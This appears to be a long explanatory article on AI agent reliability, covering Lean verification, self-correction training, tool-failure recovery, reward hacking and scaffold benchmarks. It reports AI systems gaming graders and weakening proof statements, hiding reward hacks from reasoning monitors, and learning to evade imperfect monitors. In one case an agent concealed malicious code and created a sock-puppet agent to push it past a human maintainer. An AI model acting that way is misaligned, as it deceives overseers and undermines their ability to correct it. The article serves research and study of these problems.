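However, the Lean proof does not check the accompanying article line by line. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, agree that the Lean code establishes the theorem but show that parts of it differ from OpenAI's written argument. One estimate in the article controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different formula and proof in Lean. The researchers claim only that the Lean proof can't show that the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong.

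A simpler example shows the problem. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT was given a false proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and was asked for a Lean version. It returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A loop that stops when Lean accepts a proof will stop on any valid proof, including one that replaces the argument the user wanted to check. This is harmless for someone who only needs the theorem, but it could mislead a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the original proof.

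Proofs about software have more immediate uses for coding agents. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs and report any crashes. A fuzz test that finds nothing shows only that the inputs it tried didn't cause a crash. For 239 of these test programs, the proofs cover every input under 64 MB and rule out crashes, memory errors and violations of assertions, which are conditions that the programmers said must always hold (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)).

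The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines, including roughly 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. Trying to prove a property thus checked old code as well as new, because a proof can't succeed while a counterexample exists.

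The proofs apply to compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. They rely on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86, which most PCs and servers use. A week later, Leip (2026) announced a machine-checked proof covering an x86 program running on Linux from start to finish, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 combined AI models with expert guidance, and they aim to make the method reusable for other programs.

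Errors can still enter through parts of the system that a proof assumes are correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The test found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof had not covered that code. For SP1, another system with Lean proofs, the Ethereum Foundation lists several assumptions, including that Lean's kernel, the extraction of the system's rules into Lean, and the translated RISC-V specification are correct.

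### Stating the right property

A library that answered every request with an empty file would never crash, so it could be proved crash-free while being useless. A proof that rules this out needs a statement of what the library should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also produced a proof of this stronger kind, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib algorithm follows the published standard for the format.

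Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker can't determine whether the formal model matches the actual program, or whether the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, captures what its users want. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but their examples don't depend on that interest.

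In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description from the original paper on the method. This description passed every check the researchers ran but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real software. Another study cited by Tolmach and Klaus tested an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean could process 89.5% of the translations, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

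An unfaithful translation can make a false claim provable. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. Given the false claim that it is 51, a translation model silently added the condition that x is a natural number (a whole number that isn't negative). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. An agent rewarded whenever a proof goes through has a reason to weaken its statements in this way.

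People also get specifications wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents based on three models to audit CLEVER, a benchmark in which models write programs together with proofs that they are correct. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, and the benchmark's authors accepted each finding. With those specifications, even a perfect proof checker would have passed programs that did the wrong thing and rejected some that did the right thing.

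The problem is much smaller when a trusted statement already exists. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a comparison program confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement as the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Anthropic adds that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Readers can therefore trust the result without examining 13 million lines of code. Some programming work offers a similar shortcut. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* covers translations between formal languages, where each translation must mean the same as the original. People can define that requirement once and have a computer apply it to every translation.

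Rewriting a program in another language and making it faster without changing its results both fit this pattern. A request for a new feature usually doesn't, because the requester has to decide what the feature should do in cases they may never have considered.

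## Training models to notice and fix mistakes

A check can reject faulty work, but the agent still has to repair it. Language models first learn to imitate text, most of which shows finished work rather than mistakes being fixed. Developers can add training in noticing and fixing mistakes, which tends to work better when the mistakes are the model's own. Older research on programs that learn by imitation explains why.

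### Why perfect examples are not enough

Suppose a program learns to play a racing game by copying an expert who always stays near the middle of the track. It copies the expert well there, but eventually makes a small error and drifts towards the edge. It has no examples of how to get back, so it is likely to make another error, which takes it even further from the situations it was trained on.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly such errors can accumulate. If the program errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε errors on average over T steps. This is because the program has a chance ε of making its first error at each step, and after that it may get every remaining step wrong. With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10 errors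 in 100 steps and 40 errors in 200 steps. If errors didn't lead to further errors, the program would average only 0.1 and 0.2 errors.

The researchers' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program first learns from the expert's recordings. It then drives by itself, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it gets into. DAgger adds these examples to the collection, retrains the program on all of them and repeats the process. The collection gradually comes to include the situations that the program's errors lead to.

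After enough rounds, the program's total penalty for errors exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε. Here ε is the program's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the limit grows only in proportion to T, but if the damage is permanent, u can be as large as T and the limit grows with T² again. DAgger beat earlier methods at a 3D racing game, where a driver can usually steer back onto the track, whereas an agent that has deleted a live database has no similar way to recover.

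### SCoRe

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran into the same problem when they tried to teach language models to correct themselves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) presents their method, SCoRe. The method is now mainly of historical interest because newer models do much of their checking before they answer, but the researchers' earlier failed attempts show why this kind of training is difficult.

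The model answers a problem, then receives a message saying that there might be an error and asking it to correct any error. The message is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. In one example, the model had to find a remainder after division by 7. It worked out that 4 × 6 × 8 is 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it redid the calculation and got the correct answer, 3. During training, a program compares both attempts with the known answer, but the model gets no such help during testing.

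The researchers first tried fine-tuning, which here means training a model to imitate written examples of corrections. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt many problems twice. One method, STaR, kept only the cases where the model turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another, Pair-SFT, followed a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. The table gives results as percentages of 500 competition-style maths problems.

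| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, plus right answers left alone | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, plus right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

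Every STaR training example showed a wrong answer being corrected, yet the trained model changed right answers to wrong ones even more often than it had before training. When the researchers added examples in which a right answer stayed the same, the model made this mistake less often but also corrected fewer wrong answers. With Pair-SFT, the same addition stopped the model from correcting any answers.

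Kumar and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. The first was the problem that DAgger addresses. Fine-tuning changed the mistakes the model made, so it got worse at correcting its own wrong answers even as it got better at correcting a fixed set from the original model. The second, which they call behaviour collapse, was that the fine-tuned models often made no changes on the second attempt.

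Reinforcement learning deals with the first cause, because the model practises on its current mistakes, but it did not prevent the collapse. When the researchers rewarded correct second answers, both attempts improved and the gap between them stayed about the same. A model can earn the full reward on its training problems either by correcting a poor first answer or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

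SCoRe trains the model in two stages to discourage it from repeating its first answer. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model, so the model has to learn to make its second answer better than its first. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress, α × (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. If α is 2, the reward is 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers, and −1 for a right answer followed by a wrong one.

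By this arithmetic, a model could gain by getting its first answer wrong. The maths results show no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

SCoRe improved self-correction in maths by 15.6 percentage points. Before the training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, and afterwards it rose by 4.4. Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The share of answers that the model changed from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share that it changed from wrong to right rose by only 1.2.

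In programming, the model did learn to make more repairs. Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on one set of problems and tested on another, HumanEval. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, compared with a rise from 53.7% to 56.7% without the training. With Pair-SFT, the model repaired programs written by a different model almost as well as it did with SCoRe, but its accuracy fell when it revised its own, which tests using only other models' mistakes would not have revealed.

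SCoRe also addressed Huang and colleagues' objection that earlier work on self-review ignored voting. With 32 solutions allowed per maths problem, voting among 32 separate attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting among 16 attempts, each revised once, raised it by 10.5 points.

SCoRe's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is smaller. A model trained only to get its first answer right scored 61.8% in maths with a single attempt, just 2.6 points below SCoRe's score after two attempts. The researchers trained SCoRe's model for only one round of correction, and the training required problems with known answers.

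### Checking as a by-product

In January 2025, DeepSeek published results suggesting that models could learn to check their work without such elaborate rewards. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, rewarding it only for correct final answers and for laying out its reasoning in the required format. The training included no examples of corrections and no bonus for making them. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and it began to stop, re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches.

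This training probably avoided SCoRe's collapse because it did not grade a first answer separately. The model could write any amount before giving a final answer, so any habit that made that answer more likely to be right, such as rechecking a doubtful step, earned more reward.

Researchers disagree about how much of this behavior the training created. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find occasionally. Other researchers found self-checking in the output of base models, including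 DeepSeek's, before any reinforcement learning.

Gandhi and colleagues' *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) suggests that a model's existing habits affect how much it gains from training. Given the same training on a number puzzle, a small Qwen model improved far more than a small Llama model. The Qwen model already tended to verify its work and backtrack, while the Llama model rarely did. After the researchers showed the Llama model examples of this behaviour, it improved about as much as Qwen even when the examples ended in wrong answers, so the habit of checking apparently mattered more than seeing correct solutions.

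Whether training creates a skill or makes a rare one common matters for how far training can go, though it makes little difference to someone who runs a model once. The answer seems to be different for agents. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained over many steps stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts increased.

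The researchers offer an explanation based on probability. The base model assigned nearly the same probability to the trained agent's individual actions as to its own, but was far less likely to produce the whole sequence. If a task needs 50 particular actions and a model chooses each one half the time, it will produce the full sequence about once in a quadrillion attempts. A base model could therefore be capable of every step and still never complete the task.

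### A model that grades its own proofs

Rewarding a model for correct final answers doesn't work for mathematical proofs, where the reasoning itself is the answer. DeepSeek addressed this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) by training a model to grade proofs, including its own.

The researchers began with proofs that human experts had scored as correct, partly correct or wrong. They trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict the experts' score. But a verifier could get the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score while inventing the faults. So they trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real, and made its judgment part of the verifier's reward.

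The verifier then provided the reward for a third model, which wrote proofs. In early trials, this model often rated its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes in them. The researchers changed the task so that the model had to write a proof and then assess it. About three quarters of the reward depended on the proof and a quarter on the accuracy of the assessment. A model that wrote a worthless proof and assessed it accurately could earn up to a quarter of the reward, while one that rated the same proof perfect earned nothing. The model could therefore earn more by finding and fixing faults before submitting its proof.

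As the proofs became harder to judge, the researchers ran the verifier many times on each one and used the combined results as new training examples. This replaced most of the human scoring. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Using a large amount of computing to generate and check proofs, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students.

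DeepSeek's approach extends training to work that no simple program can grade, although mathematicians largely agree about what makes a proof correct. A model's rating of a proof as correct is also weaker evidence than verification by a proof checker.

### Recovering from failed actions

Agents have to recover from failed actions as well as wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning teaches agents to do this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared it with its base version in identical situations. They used a programming task, where tests could score the code at each step, and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, where a program can calculate how good every move is.

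Training improved the model's steps after a mistake, but not its typical step. The trained model chose the better action in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of the FrozenLake situations. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, it chose the better next action 67% of the time in programming and 66% in FrozenLake. It also completed more tasks from those points, 39% compared with 23% in programming and 51% compared with 39% in FrozenLake.

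In the formula for long tasks, the training raised the repair rate but did not lower the error rate per step. In programming, scores for individual steps declined slightly during training while scores for whole tasks rose. Repairs take extra steps, so the trained model's advantage shrank when the researchers allowed fewer steps, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. Relying on repairs would also be a weakness wherever a single action can do permanent damage. An agent with this training might complete more database jobs but be no less likely to delete the wrong table.

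Grading each step could help. On FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value made the agent's results steadier when steps were limited. BFCL, a test of tool use, has no such exact values, and methods that estimated the value of steps did about as well there as rewarding the result alone.

Other researchers train agents specifically on failures. The simplest approach is to imitate good recoveries. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti (2025) deliberately broke tools and collected more than 50,000 examples of agents dealing with problems such as timeouts and inconsistent output. Training on these examples raised the recovery rate from 24% to 90%, and the agent kept 95% of its recovery performance with tools it had not seen before.

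Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* that such fixed collections go out of date as a model improves and begins to make different mistakes. Their method builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail equally badly, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them.

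The training method Fission-GRPO turns each failed attempt into a new exercise. It takes the conversation up to the failed tool call, adds an error message and has the model make several attempts to continue from there. Because the exercises come from mistakes the model has just made, they reflect its current weaknesses, much as DAgger's do. A separate model writes the error messages. It can see the correct call but must describe the fault without revealing the answer, for example by saying which kind of value a setting expects. Two people reviewed 100 of the messages and judged that 96% did not reveal the answer.

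On the multi-turn part of BFCL, Qwen3-8B completed 28.8% of the tasks before training, 42.8% after ordinary GRPO and 46.8% after Fission-GRPO. Most of the gain over GRPO came from better recovery from errors, which rose by 5.7 percentage points, while success without any errors rose by 1.8. Fission-GRPO still did better when both methods had the same number of training updates. When the researchers replaced the specific error messages with a generic one, accuracy fell to 44.0%, so more than half of the improvement over GRPO depended on the messages being specific.

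In a task that involved moving files between folders, the untrained model repeated invalid commands until the conversation broke down. After ordinary GRPO, the model detected that something was wrong but tried a command setting that did not exist. After Fission-GRPO, it searched for the file's location, then continued.

### How well recovery carries over

A general agent needs to be able to recover from mistakes with tools and problems it didn't meet in training. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on simulated customer service, which uses different tools from those used in training. Compared with ordinary GRPO, Fission-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 39% to 51% on one set of retail tasks, from 36% to 40% on a set of airline tasks and from 53% to 55% on telecom tasks. But another variant of GRPO did better than Fission-GRPO on two of the five sets.

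In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Amazon found much weaker transfer. They made about 40% of tool calls go wrong, up to a limit for each task. In some tasks the agent only had to retry. In others, one tool stayed blocked and the agent had to find another route. In a third group every route was blocked, so the right response was to stop and pass the problem on. Some faults were silent, meaning that a tool appeared to work but returned outdated or false information.

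The failures cut Qwen3-4B's success on retail tasks from 64% to 20%. Larger models had trouble too. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations. Reinforcement learning on retail tasks raised the small model's success under failures by 6.3 percentage points on new retail tasks, but by only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on BFCL.

The researchers also gave the untrained model written notes on which failures usually clear up, which tools can replace one another and when to give up. The notes raised success on the new retail tasks by 16.8 points, far more than training did. Training and notes together raised it by 20.7 points. So in this experiment a scaffold could supply much of what training was meant to teach, although somebody had to prepare the information about the tools.

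These results are hard to compare directly with PALADIN's because PALADIN's headline figure counts recoveries from failures, while Amazon's counts completed tasks. An agent can recover from a timeout and still book the wrong flight. Agents also tend to practise on clear-cut failures. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) trains agents to diagnose a failed call before trying again, using exercises made by deliberately introducing faults such as missing arguments. The paper acknowledges that agents in real use will meet other faults, including ambiguous requests and partial breakdowns.

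Human coaching can address subtler mistakes. *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adapted DAgger so that people didn't have to demonstrate the right action every time. Instead, they looked for recurring mistakes in an agent's work and wrote short hints, such as a reminder to remove duplicate institutions from a list. A program or another model found the steps where each mistake occurred. The agent's model produced better actions when given the hint, then learned to produce them without it.

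After three rounds, an agent based on Llama 3 outperformed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 at looking up information and answering questions about it. But its test questions used the same 100 templates as its training questions. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from corrections to familiar work, which is useful to a company with a steady supply of similar tasks, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar work.

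The strongest evidence for recovery training therefore comes from small models and tools that report their errors. The training can produce large gains on new tools, but the Amazon results suggest that developers can't count on them.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the developer wanted. A model told to make a program pass its tests might write the expected outputs into the code or alter the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking.

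How often a check accepts wrong work matters more in training than when an agent merely retries. When a model rarely succeeds at a task, most of the work that passes the check can be wrong, as in the earlier example of retrying, and training would reinforce the wrong work. If the wrong attempts share a trick that fools the check, the model will use the trick more often, and the check will pass a growing share of its wrong answers. A test suite that is adequate for judging a model before training can therefore become inadequate as the model is trained to pass it.

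Adding a penalty for getting caught does not necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that receives a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a rule. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them. Success earns one point, and getting caught loses one. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the agent earns an average of 0.6 points by breaking the rules and 0.4 by following them.

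The monitor would have to catch more than half of the violations to make obedience the better strategy. Even then, training would favour any kind of violation that the monitor caught less often. Baum concludes that further training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. Separate training in good behaviour may not prevent this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them.

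In one training run, Google mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a later model, describes the effect, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes its figures. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

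If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run without the accidental penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty was the cause. The run was small and did not feed into any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

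A model's reasoning may become dishonest even when developers leave it alone. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that several open models consistently learned to hack during training. When training included a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models hacked while writing as though they were solving the problem properly. Developers can't always drop that penalty, since Chen and colleagues found that without it their agent soon did little but repeat itself.

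Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, sees such behaviour as a serious danger. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of AI seizing control within three years. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in another lecture that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator wants.

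His example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent working on a challenge had posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code. The episode also shows a risk in training agents to persist after a setback. A blocked tool and a person's refusal can both look like failed actions, but an agent should look for a way around only the blocked tool.

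### Possible remedies

Better graders are the most direct remedy. Developers can add tests, keep some of them hidden, and look through high-scoring attempts for tricks before training reinforces them. According to the summary accompanying Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach is more likely than not to keep AI that is far more capable than people under control.

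Another approach is to reward a model for reporting its failures honestly. OpenAI tested this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting a shortcut does not reduce the reward for the answer. This removes the incentive for concealment that the accidental penalty created in Google's run. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke the rules without admitting it in about 4% of cases. People can use the reports to decide which work to distrust, but the method does not stop the model from taking shortcuts or reveal mistakes the model has not noticed.

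Rewarding an agent for admitting failure could also teach it to give up too early. For this reason, Chen and colleagues gave no reward for stopping, even on tasks they had made impossible. Suppose success earns one point, an honest report of failure earns a quarter of a point, and a false claim of success earns nothing. An agent that can't tell when it has failed will claim success every time it tries, so it does better to give up at once on any task where its chance of success is below 25%. An agent that always recognises its failures loses nothing by trying first, because it still gets the quarter point if it fails.

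## Comparisons of the software built around a model

A developer can also change the scaffold instead of training the model. In Amazon's experiment with failing tools, written notes in the scaffold helped a small model more than reinforcement learning did. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that a scaffold is also quicker and cheaper to change than a model. But researchers disagree about how much scaffolds improve reliability and whether better models will make them unnecessary.

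### What the parts of a scaffold prevent

Most parts of a scaffold exist because agents kept failing in a particular way. Clear error messages, for example, deal with failed tool calls. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that on two tests of scientific computing, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call. Agents that repaired a failed call or a missed instruction partway through a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Easier tasks may explain some of that gap, but an agent can only repair an error it notices, and a clear message makes it more likely to notice.

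Progress files deal with agents' loss of memory between sessions. In November 2025, Justin Young of Anthropic described a scaffold for agents that build whole applications, such as a copy of the chat program Slack, over many sessions. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Young's article, later agents sometimes saw a half-built program and declared the project finished. AI Engineer (2026) says that the scaffold has a first agent write a list of required features, each marked as passing or failing its tests, and a progress file that every later session reads before starting work.

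The first agent also sets up Git, a program that stores successive versions of the code. If a new feature breaks an old one, the agent can go back to the last version that worked, which Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness* calls the agent's "undo mechanism".

Sometimes an agent has too much memory. In a follow-up article from March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work early as it approached what it treated as the limit of its context window. Replacing the record with a summary did not fully fix the problem, but starting a fresh agent with a written handover did.

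The same article shows that a separate reviewer can catch errors a model misses on its own. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program that lets people design simple video games. Working alone, the model produced an editor that looked right, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The engineer then gave the same request to a scaffold with three agents. One wrote a plan, one built the program, and one opened it in a browser and clicked through it as a user would, checking 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The resulting game was playable, but the run cost more than 20 times as much.

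The reviewer needed several rounds of adjustment before it was useful. In early runs it found real faults, decided they were minor and approved the work. The engineer still found it far easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

A retry limit stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, as Zhang and colleagues' untrained model did when it had to move files. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents with agents in real use, including runaway loops and endless retries.

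Pausing before an irreversible action protects against mistakes that retrying can't fix. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. In a simulated airline, this mistake lowers the agent's score, but in real use the card would be charged. A scaffold could prevent the charge by showing the customer the card and waiting for approval.

### The same model in different scaffolds

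Examples like these show that a technique can work, but not how much it helps on average. To measure that, researchers run the same model in several scaffolds on the same tasks.

With older models, SWE-agent, the 2024 scaffold that reports undefined names after each edit, clearly outperformed the deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares the two on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of the problems and SWE-agent solved 9.6 percentage points more. With the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent's advantage shrank to 4.1 points.

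A model can also be too weak to benefit from an elaborate scaffold. On 300 harder problems, DeepSeek-R1 did little better with the coding scaffold OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode helped DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 more. But with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the four models, the two scaffolds scored almost the same, 34.3% and 33.7%.

Kapoor and colleagues covered more kinds of work, running nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On two benchmarks, they compared a scaffold designed for the task with a general one. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

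No scaffold was best for every model. On a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. Scaffolds and test environments also caused failures. In about 40% of failed runs on three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. One customer-service scaffold included test questions among its examples, so the researchers had to discard its results.

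The leaderboard had grown to 29,923 runs by October 2026, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), but many combinations of model and scaffold were still missing. Its averages therefore can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

### Claude Code on two tests

The largest effect appeared when the leaderboard's researchers replaced CORE-Agent, the scaffold they had built for CORE-Bench Hard, with Anthropic's Claude Code. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's latest model, did far better with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent.

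| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

After the researchers corrected grading errors, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 95%. Claude Code outperformed CORE-Agent and also cost less, at $87 for a full run compared with $169, according to the leaderboard's pages on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*.

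With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 appeared worse than Opus 4.1. The researchers suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

Two months later, METR (2026) tested the same model and scaffold and found no advantage. METR normally measures time horizons with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent acts, reads the result and acts again in a simple loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated one. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code using Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex using GPT-5.

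METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data to see how much the results depended on the choice of tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, close to the 50% expected of two equally good scaffolds. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

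Some mistakes came from features meant to help. Claude Code encourages the model to keep a to-do list. In one run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. Companies build these scaffolds mainly for people who check in on the work, so a test without human input may understate their value. METR also used the standard GPT-5 rather than the version trained for Codex.

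The two results are consistent if the choice of scaffold matters mostly when one scaffold holds the model back. Claude Code was far better than a scaffold full of detailed instructions written for older models, but no better than a bare loop. This explanation is a guess, because the tasks also differed, but later comparisons support it. On 53 programming tasks in *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% with Codex, while Claude Opus 5 solved 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% with Claude Code. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna found and fixed unreported bugs in 35.0% to 42.5% of 40 tasks, depending on which of five scaffolds it used, a spread that could easily be due to chance.

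A poor match between model and scaffold can still make an agent unreliable. *When Agents Fail* (2026) measured how often runs on 45 software problems reached a valid end, whether or not the agent had fixed the bug. Kimi K2.7 did so in 26% to 64% of runs, depending on the scaffold. A DeepSeek model reached a valid end almost every time in every scaffold, but its best average success rate was 36%.

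### When teams of agents help

Some scaffolds divide a job among several agents, which may be copies of one model with different instructions, in the hope that they can work in parallel and catch one another's mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models and six benchmarks. They compared five arrangements in 260 combinations, giving single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

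In an independent team, the agents work separately and the scaffold joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the agents message one another.

| Arrangement | Average success | Average turns per task | Estimated spread of errors |
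|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

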